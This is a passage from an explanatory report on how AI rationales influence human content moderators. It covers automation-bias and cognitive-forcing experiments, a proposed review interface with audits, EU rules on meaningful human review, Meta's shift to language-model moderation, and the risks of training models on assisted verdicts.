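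A rationale's wording can also pressure a reviewer, even in a tool that passes all five tests. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers had trained a version of GPT-2, now long out of date, to favour the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw its output phrased as a recommendation to call the police, and others saw it phrased as a flag for risk of violence.

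Participants without AI advice showed no significant bias. Among clinicians who saw the biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Biased flags produced no significant difference in either group. But flags also made unbiased advice less effective. An unbiased model's recommendation to call the police multiplied non-experts' odds of doing so by 2.87, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.18, which could be due to chance. For the festival comment, "may liken people to non-humans" would probably put less pressure on a moderator than "you should remove this comment", whether or not the model is right.

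### Checking pre-filled emission tables

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when disagreeing with an AI takes extra work. They hired 2,784 US crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. One screen showed a company's table and gave its 2020 Scope 3 emissions (indirect emissions, such as those from business travel) as 533 "according to the AI". The annotator had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand and knew the right answers from an earlier expert-labelled dataset.

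Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three served to create an impression of the AI, and the researchers measured performance on the other seven, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. They varied three features of the task at random:

| Feature | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Annotators had to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect | Fewer corrections, more missed errors and fewer needless corrections, with accuracy at 68%, compared with 66% without the requirement |
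| The first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| The most accurate 10% of annotators received a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful difference |

Beck and colleagues emphasise that requiring corrections led people to accept more wrong suggestions. But the requirement did not make annotators less accurate overall. They were two points more accurate in the simple comparison, and about equally accurate in a regression that controlled for their age, attitudes and other characteristics. People who want to avoid typing will leave some errors in place, but also some right answers that they would otherwise have changed. An annotator who has to look for the right value may also discover that the AI's suggestion was correct.

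The other two null results have limits. Three bad suggestions did not make people distrust the AI later, but a moderator may work with the same model for months. The bonus was small, and many annotators may have assumed they had no chance of reaching the top tenth.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. However, sceptics had an advantage in this test because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every one. If a model is wrong on 10% of posts, a sceptic's needless corrections would lower accuracy much more.

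How often annotators caught an error also depended on its type. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the task's definitions, even though those definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Moderators may likewise notice a misquoted comment more easily than a rationale that overlooks a policy exception.

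People disagree less often when disagreeing takes more work. This finding is the most likely to carry over to moderation, since survey researchers have found the same pattern when certain answers lead to extra questions. Whether this makes moderators more or less accurate depends on how often the model is wrong and how many of the moderators' objections are sound. The two-point gain in accuracy is a poor guide because posts, unlike emission tables, often have no single right answer. The experiment also had no unaided baseline and was too short to show the effects of fatigue.

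Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. On a platform, a moderator could reject a rationale with one click and leave a colleague to write the explanation. That colleague would have to ask why it was rejected if the reason was not obvious, so the arrangement suits clear mistakes better than disputes about what a writer meant.

### Making people think first

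Extra work can also be useful if everyone must do it before deciding. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion and makes people think about the case. Vasconcelos et al. describe such steps as changing the trade-offs people weigh, because they make some mental effort unavoidable.

The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 crowdworkers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it had failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed that the AI was "processing the image". The table gives the share of answers that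 identified the right ingredient, with the three forcing designs combined because they did not differ significantly:

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion and reasons at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions but did not improve the overall result. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people without AI. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was roughly 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing, so some of the people who resisted bad advice probably resisted good advice too.

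Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding thought gained more on a stricter measure, which required choosing the best replacement as well as the right ingredient. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their score from 2% to 11%, compared with a non-significant rise from 3% to 6% for other participants. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the right ingredient.

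Later results are mixed. Agudo and colleagues tested the judge-first design on criminal cases in which all the testimony pointed towards guilt or innocence. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants, and the AI was wrong about the last one. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% chose the right level of guilt, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. But after the judge-first group saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answers, only 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people, the judge-first group again made better first judgments, but there was no significant difference once people had seen the AI's assessment.

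Few people in either experiment adopted the wrong assessment. In the first, only 16.7% did, and many of the inaccurate answers were "medium". Wrong advice therefore seems to have made people doubt a sound judgment more than it persuaded them of the wrong one. A moderator who can choose only "keep" or "remove" has no middle option, so the same doubt could leave the verdict unchanged or reverse it.

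*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites findings that forcing can even increase automation bias, and mentions physicians who stop responding to repeated alerts. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most of the evidence comes from single sessions. With repeated use, a step that at first makes someone stop and think may become a reflex within days.

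Other designs change what the help contains. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, reduced overreliance in two tasks: finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. A prompt to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental load. Users thought a different prompt, to consider what would happen if a step changed, was more helpful. Using both prompts gave no further benefit and may have done harm, so adding more questions is not a reliable way to make people more careful.

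Each design has a drawback in a review queue. A 30-second delay could raise the average time per post at Snapchat from 18 seconds to 48, unless moderators used the wait to reach their decision. Showing rationales only on request leaves some unread, since people may look only when in doubt, as most of the Snapchat moderators did with policy explanations. Having people judge first adds a step and may attach them to their first answer. In the Spanish translation study by Ki and colleagues, people kept a wrong first decision more often than they abandoned a right one. This attachment is not always strong, since the wrong AI assessment unsettled many people who had just judged the criminal case correctly.

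### The case for a required rationale

If rationales appear only on request, a moderator who asks for one only when in doubt will not see it for a post whose harm they have not noticed. For example, a moderator who sees nothing wrong with the BiasX post about something "too heavy for you" has no reason to ask for help. The expert explanations that improved accuracy on such posts appeared without a request.

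A required rationale can also make decisions more consistent. If some moderators open an explanation of a second meaning of "alien" and others do not, the same comment may get different verdicts depending on who reviews it.

Moderators do not necessarily resent such help. In the study by Calabrese and colleagues, 84% preferred coloured tags on the post to a general statement of the policy rule. The tags made 36% of the moderators significantly faster and 12% slower, while the policy rule made 20% faster and 28% slower. Every moderator who was slower with the tags had seen them in the first part of the experiment, when moderators may still have been getting used to the posts.

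These are good arguments for required information, but that information can be shown without a verdict. In the toxicity experiment reported in *ComplLLM*, written cues raised accuracy when they came from a model trained to find information that the labels already on the screen did not reflect. A bare prediction did not raise accuracy, and neither did cues chosen by a different method. A platform could therefore require moderators to see the silver masks or the second meaning of "alien", and leave any argument for removal optional. A compulsory cue is not advisory by the strict definition, because the moderator has to spend time on it, but it takes the same time whichever verdict they choose.

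### Showing rationales only on hard posts

Showing help only on hard posts would save time. If a pair of arguments takes 19 seconds to read and appears on one post in five, it adds an average of about four seconds per post. The platform would need a way to find the hard posts before a moderator sees them.

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, tested one possible signal, the length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For each of 15 pairs of invented social media posts, 1,854 US adults chose the post more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5, judged the same pairs. Davidson made some pairs hard by using the same slur in both posts, so that people had to weigh other details, such as the topic or the replies. People took 31% longer on these pairs, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306%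 longer.

How closely people's time matched the length of the models' reasoning depended on whether Davidson compared single pairs or group averages:

| What Davidson compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Single pairs | 0.15–0.19 |
| Averages for pairs with the same slurs, topics and user identities | 0.35–0.41 |
| Averages for pairs with the same slurs and topics | 0.74–0.80 |
| Averages for pairs with the same slurs | 0.85–0.93 |

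A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in people's times, so the length of the reasoning about one post only weakly predicts how long a particular moderator will need. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual readers, but it does not create the match by itself, because averages over random groups of the same size gave correlations of only 0.14 to 0.19. Reasoning length therefore looks more useful for finding kinds of posts that tend to be hard, such as those with reclaimed slurs, than for ranking single posts in a queue.

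Models and people also agreed less on the pairs that produced long reasoning. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned longest, it chose the same post as the person 51% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the fifth where it reasoned least, they agreed 75% to 95% of the time. The pairs had no correct answers and only one person judged each, so the models were not necessarily wrong. Still, a platform that used reasoning length to decide when to show rationales would show them where the model is least likely to agree with a person. A single rationale is a poor choice in those cases, and cues or arguments for both labels would be safer.

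Choosing between two posts is different from deciding about one. A model can also seem sure and still be wrong, as GPT-4o was on some of the Korean comments, and moderators would get no help on those posts. They may also learn that a post without a rationale is supposed to be easy, and look at it less carefully.

### A worked interface

A tool for the festival comment could use four screens.

Screen 1 shows the moderator the comment, the photograph, the thread and a searchable copy of the policy, but no label, score or rationale. The moderator chooses "keep", "remove" or "unsure", none of which is preselected. For most posts, they then go straight to screen 4.

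**Screen 2** shows two short cues if the post is of a kind that the platform has found hard to judge. One reads "The dancers at the front wear silver masks" and links to an enlarged part of the photograph. The other reads "'Alien' can also mean a foreigner" and links to a dictionary. Neither cue includes a suggested verdict. The platform shows this screen whatever the moderator chose on screen 1, so that moderators who saw no problem also see the cues.

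On Screen 3, the moderator can press a button to see an argument for "hateful" and one for "not hateful", side by side in random order. Miller objects that existing forcing designs explain only the machine's recommendation. Showing both arguments avoids this. Below them is the question "What does each argument assume?" For the festival comment, one argument depends on "they" meaning Somalis and the other on it meaning people in masks. The moderator does not have to write an answer and can skip the screen.

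The moderator decides on screen 4, where neither button is preselected, so confirming the first answer takes as many clicks as changing it. After either verdict, the moderator writes one sentence in their own words, and no button copies the model's text. The platform chooses posts for second review at random or by the severity of the penalty. It does not count time on screens 2 and 3 towards any quota, or agreement with the model towards any score.

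The evidence for these steps varies:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing model output | Experiments found better first judgments when the AI was wrong, but no reliable gain in final ones (Agudo and colleagues) |
| Cues without a verdict | An experiment with crowdworkers on toxic conversations (*ComplLLM*) |
| Choosing hard kinds of posts by reasoning length | A correlation with people's response times, and no test of whether it improves decisions (Davidson) |
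| Arguments for both labels | Experiments found gains when the AI was wrong, with possible losses when it was right |
| Opening arguments with a button | Mixed, with less overreliance in the meal experiment but no gain in the income experiment by Kornowicz |
| Question about assumptions | One experiment on plans for writing tasks, where people had to engage with the question (Ghosh and colleagues) |
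| Equal work for both verdicts | Indirect, from an experiment in which extra work reduced corrections (Beck and colleagues) |
| Own words, random second reviews, and the rules on quotas and scores | Design judgment |

Using all four screens together is also a design judgment, so a platform should test the whole sequence and drop any screen that adds nothing.

### Auditing the interface

The platform can measure the effect of the help by randomly withholding screens 2 and 3 from one in ten of the posts that would normally have them. Random selection makes the two groups of posts comparable. Experts who see no model output then label a random sample of posts from each group. If moderators are right about 80% of the time, labelling 1,000 posts per group would measure the difference in accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points. Smaller samples could miss an effect large enough to matter.

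The platform also needs to know what happens when the help is wrong, so it plants errors in the notes on test posts. These are old posts with settled answers, so the verdicts affect no user. A planted note on the festival comment might describe the masks as face veils. Other moderators judge the same posts with correct notes or without help. Calabrese and colleagues edited their planted explanations by hand because they feared that obvious errors would make moderators ignore all the explanations. For the same reason, a platform should plant errors like the ones its own model makes. Beck and colleagues recommend spreading such checks throughout a task instead of putting them all at the start.

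These measurements show how many wrong notes the platform can tolerate. Suppose moderators are right on 78% of hard posts without help, on 90% with correct notes and on 60% with wrong ones. If 20% of the notes are wrong, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%, six points better than without help. If 40% are wrong, accuracy falls to 78%, the same as without help. The estimate assumes that wrong notes fall on posts of average difficulty, so the platform should check it against the posts where it withheld the notes.

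Finally, the platform should keep a set of unaided labels for evaluating its models. Answers from screen 1 may be unsuitable, because moderators who expect cues on the next screen may take less care over their first answer. A separate random sample, which moderators know comes without any help, avoids this problem and also lets the platform watch for growing dependence on the model. If answers on screen 1 become less accurate over the months while answers on the separate sample do not, moderators have started to put off careful reading until after they see the model's notes.

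## When assisted review counts as human review

Even with a well-designed review tool, moderators will agree with the model on most posts, and the platform will record those verdicts as human decisions. Suppose three moderators remove the festival comment after reading a rationale that calls it hateful, and the platform logs three identical human reviews. The first moderator has ten seconds per post and reads only the rationale. The second thinks the writer meant the masks, but the tool allows only a supervisor to overrule the model. The third opens the thread, finds that the writer has been mocking the town's Somalis all evening, and agrees with the model.

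Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are automated except for a person who rubber-stamps the results. Its three examples are social media content moderation, self-driving cars, and border searches based on passenger records. The distinction matters legally because a company can try to avoid the rules on purely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve".

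The argument for treating such approval as automation is that the verdict would have been the same whatever the moderator thought. To make a real difference, a moderator needs the authority to change the verdict, enough time to examine the post and enough information to judge it. Ordinary moderators spend about 10 to 30 seconds on a post, according to *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024), and reading a rationale can take up much of that time. A moderator can also seem to have plenty of information and still lack what is needed to judge the post. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, Wisniak describes a moderator who doesn't know a subject and bases a decision on an elaborate text that the model made up.

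Agreeing with good advice is still a form of judgment. An editor who cuts a sentence on a lawyer's advice has decided to cut it, even if only the lawyer saw the problem. If moderators had to disagree now and then to prove their independence, they would have to reject some sound advice. A quick decision does not prove a lack of thought either, since a moderator can recognise an explicit death threat in a few seconds.

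People who count assisted review as human review and people who don't can both accept a test based on what would have happened if the rationale had been wrong. A moderator who checked the thread would probably have noticed the error and could have kept the comment. A moderator without the authority to keep it could have noticed the error but not acted on it. Nobody can run this test on a single past decision, but a platform can run it on a queue by planting wrong rationales. A moderator who has the authority, time and information but still accepts a bad rationale has made a careless decision. If most moderators using the same tool do so, the platform is at least partly to blame.

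The rate at which moderators agree with the model is not enough to determine whether assisted review counts as human review. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 posts, and two teams each overrule it 40 times, so both agree with it 96% of the time. One team overrules it only when it is wrong and reaches 990 correct verdicts. The other overrules it at random, fixing about 2 mistakes and creating about 38, and reaches about 914.

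### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act does not require a person to make the first decision about a post. Article 16(6), as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, allows platforms to use automated means to decide on user reports if they disclose this to the person who made the report. The decision must still be timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective.

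Article 17 requires the platform to tell the person who wrote the post which facts it relied on, which rule it applied and why the post breaks that rule. Where applicable, the platform must also describe its use of automated means "in taking the decision". Those words seem to cover a rationale that a moderator consulted, even though the moderator chose the verdict. If a moderator removed the festival comment because of earlier mockery in the thread, a notice copied from a rationale that mentions only the word "aliens" would not give the facts the moderator relied on.

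Human involvement becomes compulsory when a user complains about a decision. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not "solely on the basis of automated ...". Micro and small companies are generally exempt.

One reading of the ban on purely automated decisions is that a qualified person must consider every complaint. A looser reading is that staff may supervise a system that handles most complaints. Griffin and Stallman (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argue that having people review every contested automated decision is neither practical nor desirable. They see the main purposes of human involvement as correcting errors and bias and justifying decisions in terms users can understand. The stricter reading is closer to the wording, since the ban applies to the decisions themselves and not just to the system as a whole.

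Article 20(4) also requires a platform to reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. A reviewer who handles complaints therefore needs to see the user's arguments and be able to reverse the decision or pass it promptly to someone who can. The article does not specify how long the reviewer must spend, whether the reviewer may see a rationale on the screen, or whether they may see it before forming a view.

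Users often cannot tell what kind of review they received. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes a case from Britain, where the EU law does not apply. TikTok removed a video in which a fact checker explained how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok said automated systems had identified the supposed violation, and it rejected the appeal without a meaningful explanation. Full Fact asked publicly whether a person had watched the video. TikTok then reinstated it and called the removal a moderation error.

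The Act also requires platforms to publish moderation reports that describe any use of automated means, with indicators of accuracy, possible error rates and safeguards (Article 15(1)(e)). A platform could meet this requirement with the error rate of its model alone, although the important measure for assisted review is how often moderators are right when the model is wrong.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

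Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Awareness is a modest goal, since the annotators studied by Schroeder and colleagues knew the labels came from AI and still adopted many of them. The power to disregard the output is more useful, and is part of what makes a rationale advisory. But Article 14 does not forbid designers from showing a recommendation before reviewers make their own judgment, and it sets no limit on how often reviewers may accept wrong recommendations.

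Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which do not include ordinary moderation tools. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and elections, but content moderation is not among them. The elections heading covers systems intended to influence how people vote, which is not the purpose of a tool that checks posts against a policy. The employment heading includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so an AI system that grades moderators might be high-risk even if the system that labels the posts is not.

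The rules for the uses in Annex III are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

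### Decisions that "draw strongly" on a score

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, has come closest to addressing nominal human decisions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which details it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

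The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case saw a problem with the argument that only the lender had made the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the details.

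The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The National Law Review explains that this rejected SCHUFA's view that only the user of a score makes a decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* adds that the result would be the same even if bank staff were involved, because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court then sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law allowed the scoring.

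A label such as "hateful, 0.62" resembles a credit score, and moderators who nearly always follow it resemble the bank staff. But the ruling is hard to apply to moderation. In that case, one company had the information and another refused the loan. A platform that runs its own model has both roles, so the gap that troubled the Wiesbaden court is smaller. The effect on the user must also be serious. Removing one comment about a festival probably isn't serious enough, but suspending an account that provides someone's income could be.

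*What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, defines solely automated decisions as those without meaningful human involvement. It advises companies to assess whether there is such involvement at each stage of their moderation process. The guidance predates Britain's 2025 changes to its data law. In the EU, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites official guidelines under which a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement". Under those guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

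The words "draws strongly" remain hard to apply to a rationale. Both teams in the example above agreed with the model 96% of the time, and a court that looked only at this figure would treat them alike. Evidence of what moderators do when the model is wrong would help a platform defend its process. A display that recommends nothing might also help, because it gives reviewers no single answer to draw on. For example, Sekwenz and colleagues showed arguments for and against several provisions to people reporting illegal posts.

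| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open for a review tool |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Specific reasons for the user, including any use of automated means in the decision | What the moderator sees, and whether there is a moderator at all |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, with none taken solely by automated means | Time per complaint, and whether and when to show a rationale |
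| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can understand, distrust and override | Everything in ordinary moderation, which is not on the high-risk list |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Limits and safeguards for automated decisions with serious effects, even if someone else formally acts on the output | How much reliance is too much, and how to prove independent judgment |

Article 22 may change. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

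### What makes involvement meaningful

The laws require human involvement but give little detail about what makes it effective. In *Factors That Matter*, Mahlow (2026) tries to fill this gap with an integrative literature review, which combines different kinds of research, such as experiments, interviews and theoretical papers. The method suits the subject because academic disciplines define the "human in the loop" differently. Building on earlier conceptual work, Mahlow identifies 14 factors that influence whether people are meaningfully involved in partly or fully automated moderation decisions. Platforms and regulators can use them to evaluate existing systems and plan new ones.

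Mahlow also works on a research project at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, which has studied similar questions in banking. The institute's *Human in the Loop?* mentions several conditions that are relevant to rationales, including the reviewer's qualifications, their ability to influence the automated process and the rules on liability. In lending, it distinguishes staff who can review a prepared decision in full from those who can only make changes or must follow fixed criteria. A moderator who only has to check that the rationale cites a real policy clause is like the staff who must follow fixed criteria. They may do the check perfectly without considering whether "They look like aliens" is an insult.

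A list of factors can guide an audit, but it doesn't establish how many can be missing before a decision no longer counts as human. In *Better Together* (2026), Stenzel and Kettemann, two other members of the project, argue that the Digital Services Act overlooks how people and machines produce decisions together, and that simply adding a human is too narrow a remedy. They propose a code of conduct for human-machine interaction in moderation. Kettemann presented such a code to European regulators in November 2025, according to Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg.

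### Giving reasons in hard cases

Huang argues that reasons are the most valuable thing a language model can contribute, whereas the discussion so far has treated rationales mainly as a risk to the moderator's judgment. The argument depends on distinguishing easy cases, which have clear answers, from hard ones, where reasonable people disagree. On easy cases, a platform should be accurate, fast and transparent. On hard ones, there may be no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy, so a decision's legitimacy depends on the quality of its reasons and whether users can take part in the process.

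Huang gives four sources of difficulty. The facts may be unclear, as when a user calls someone a "Cheesehead", which can be an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan or an old slur against the Dutch. The rule may be vague, or two rules may conflict, as they did when Facebook removed the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. A rule's wording may also go against its purpose. Facebook once removed a comment for calling another user a "cowardly bot", and the Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions, agreed that the removal followed the rules but overturned it.

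Judges have similar disagreements. Huang counts 43 free speech decisions by the US Supreme Court over about 20 years, 26 of them with dissenting opinions. People don't treat these dissents as a sign that the Court's accuracy is low, but they do expect its judges to explain their decisions. Huang proposes that platforms explain theirs too, with language models supplying context and drafting explanations while experts decide.

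This is a good argument for showing moderators background and competing considerations, but a weaker one for having a model write the justification. Huang suggests that models can write good explanations once a person has supplied the verdict, which would save experts time. But models can also write a plausible argument for the opposite verdict, as GPT-3 did for tweets and GPT-4o did for common-sense questions. An explanation written to fit whatever verdict the model is given doesn't show the user why the moderator chose that verdict. Huang accepts that models hallucinate and have biases, but still expects their explanations to be convincing enough to satisfy most users. This is worrying because convincing explanations also led people to accept wrong answers in earlier experiments.

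Accuracy still matters in hard cases. For example, there is a correct answer to whether the dancers wore masks, even if people disagree about what the writer meant. A model's reasons can make a decision more legitimate only if their facts are right and the moderator actually relied on those reasons.

### Replacing reviewers at Meta

Huang advised platforms against replacing ordinary moderators with language models on easy cases, because the models were slow and expensive, and against replacing experts on hard ones. Meta has since replaced roughly half of its human moderation requests with language models, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

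Meta says that in tests since March, its models have made 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its policies and caught 10% more real violations. The first figure is relative, so if human reviewers were wrong on 10% of posts, the models would be wrong on 8.7%. An average like this can also hide large differences between languages or groups of users. Huang argues that even a system that is 99.99% accurate would be worrying if minorities suffered most of the remaining errors.

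Some employees object to the pace. One insider told the newspaper that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly reduce their reach, and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid change. Contractors are already losing their jobs. The newspaper reports expected savings of billions of dollars a year, while Meta says it is making the change for quality reasons.

If models take over most routine reviews, the remaining human reviews will matter more. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) notes that the posts left to people are often the most complex and distressing, and that large platforms often outsource them to workers in precarious conditions in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Moderators most need time to question a rationale when they review these posts.

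The Oversight Board welcomed some of Meta's plans in March, including better explanations for users and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. It also warned of hallucinations, bias and trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and called for independent oversight during the transition. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a research project, announced on 1 October, to produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board can draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It asked the public how platforms should send posts to human reviewers, handle appeals, prevent hallucinated output and audit their models. None of these questions directly covers how a model's reasons affect the reviewer who receives them, although research on escalation and audits could examine this effect.

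A submission from CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, shows why the quality of those reasons matters. CyberWell expects language models to free human teams for complex cases but warns that the models can miss coded language. Its example is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji ("juice" sounds like "Jews"). If the model's rationale treated the emoji as a carton of fruit juice, a reviewer who didn't know the code would formally be the human in the process but would lack the knowledge to correct the rationale.

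### Training the next model on assisted verdicts

The Decoder reports that Meta's moderation models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If reviewers were shown a model's rationale when they made those decisions, the next model learns partly from the earlier one.

Assisted verdicts can look like better training data than unaided ones. In the earlier example, a model's help raised reviewers' overall accuracy from 80% to 89.5% but halved their accuracy on the posts the model got wrong.

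Suppose many of the model's mistakes involve one kind of post, such as jokes about costumes that it wrongly labels racist. Out of 100 such jokes, reviewers working alone wrongly remove 20, and reviewers who see the model's rationale remove 60. A new model trained to predict the more common verdict for each kind of post will keep these jokes if it is trained on the unaided reviewers' decisions, but remove them if it is trained on the assisted reviewers' decisions. In the second case, it will then give the next group of reviewers the same bad argument.

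The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are random, training can average many of them out, and the assisted verdicts may well produce a better model. In this simple example, a mistake becomes permanent once reviewers accept it more than half the time on the same kind of post.

Replacing reviewers adds a separate problem, because posts that the model handles alone receive no human verdict. If the model is confidently wrong about some of them, as GPT-4o was about some Korean comments, nobody corrects the training data unless a user complains. Tests may also miss these errors, since testing a model against verdicts made with its help inflates its score. Huang mentions that Facebook used a separate panel of three reviewers to check its moderators' decisions. Such a panel is an independent check only if its members do not see the rationale the moderators saw.

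A platform can limit the problem by recording what the moderator saw before reaching each verdict. Developers could then give more weight to verdicts made without model output and closely examine those in which a moderator overruled a rationale. Training a new model only on the overruled cases would be a mistake, because the data would include the old model's errors but none of its correct answers.
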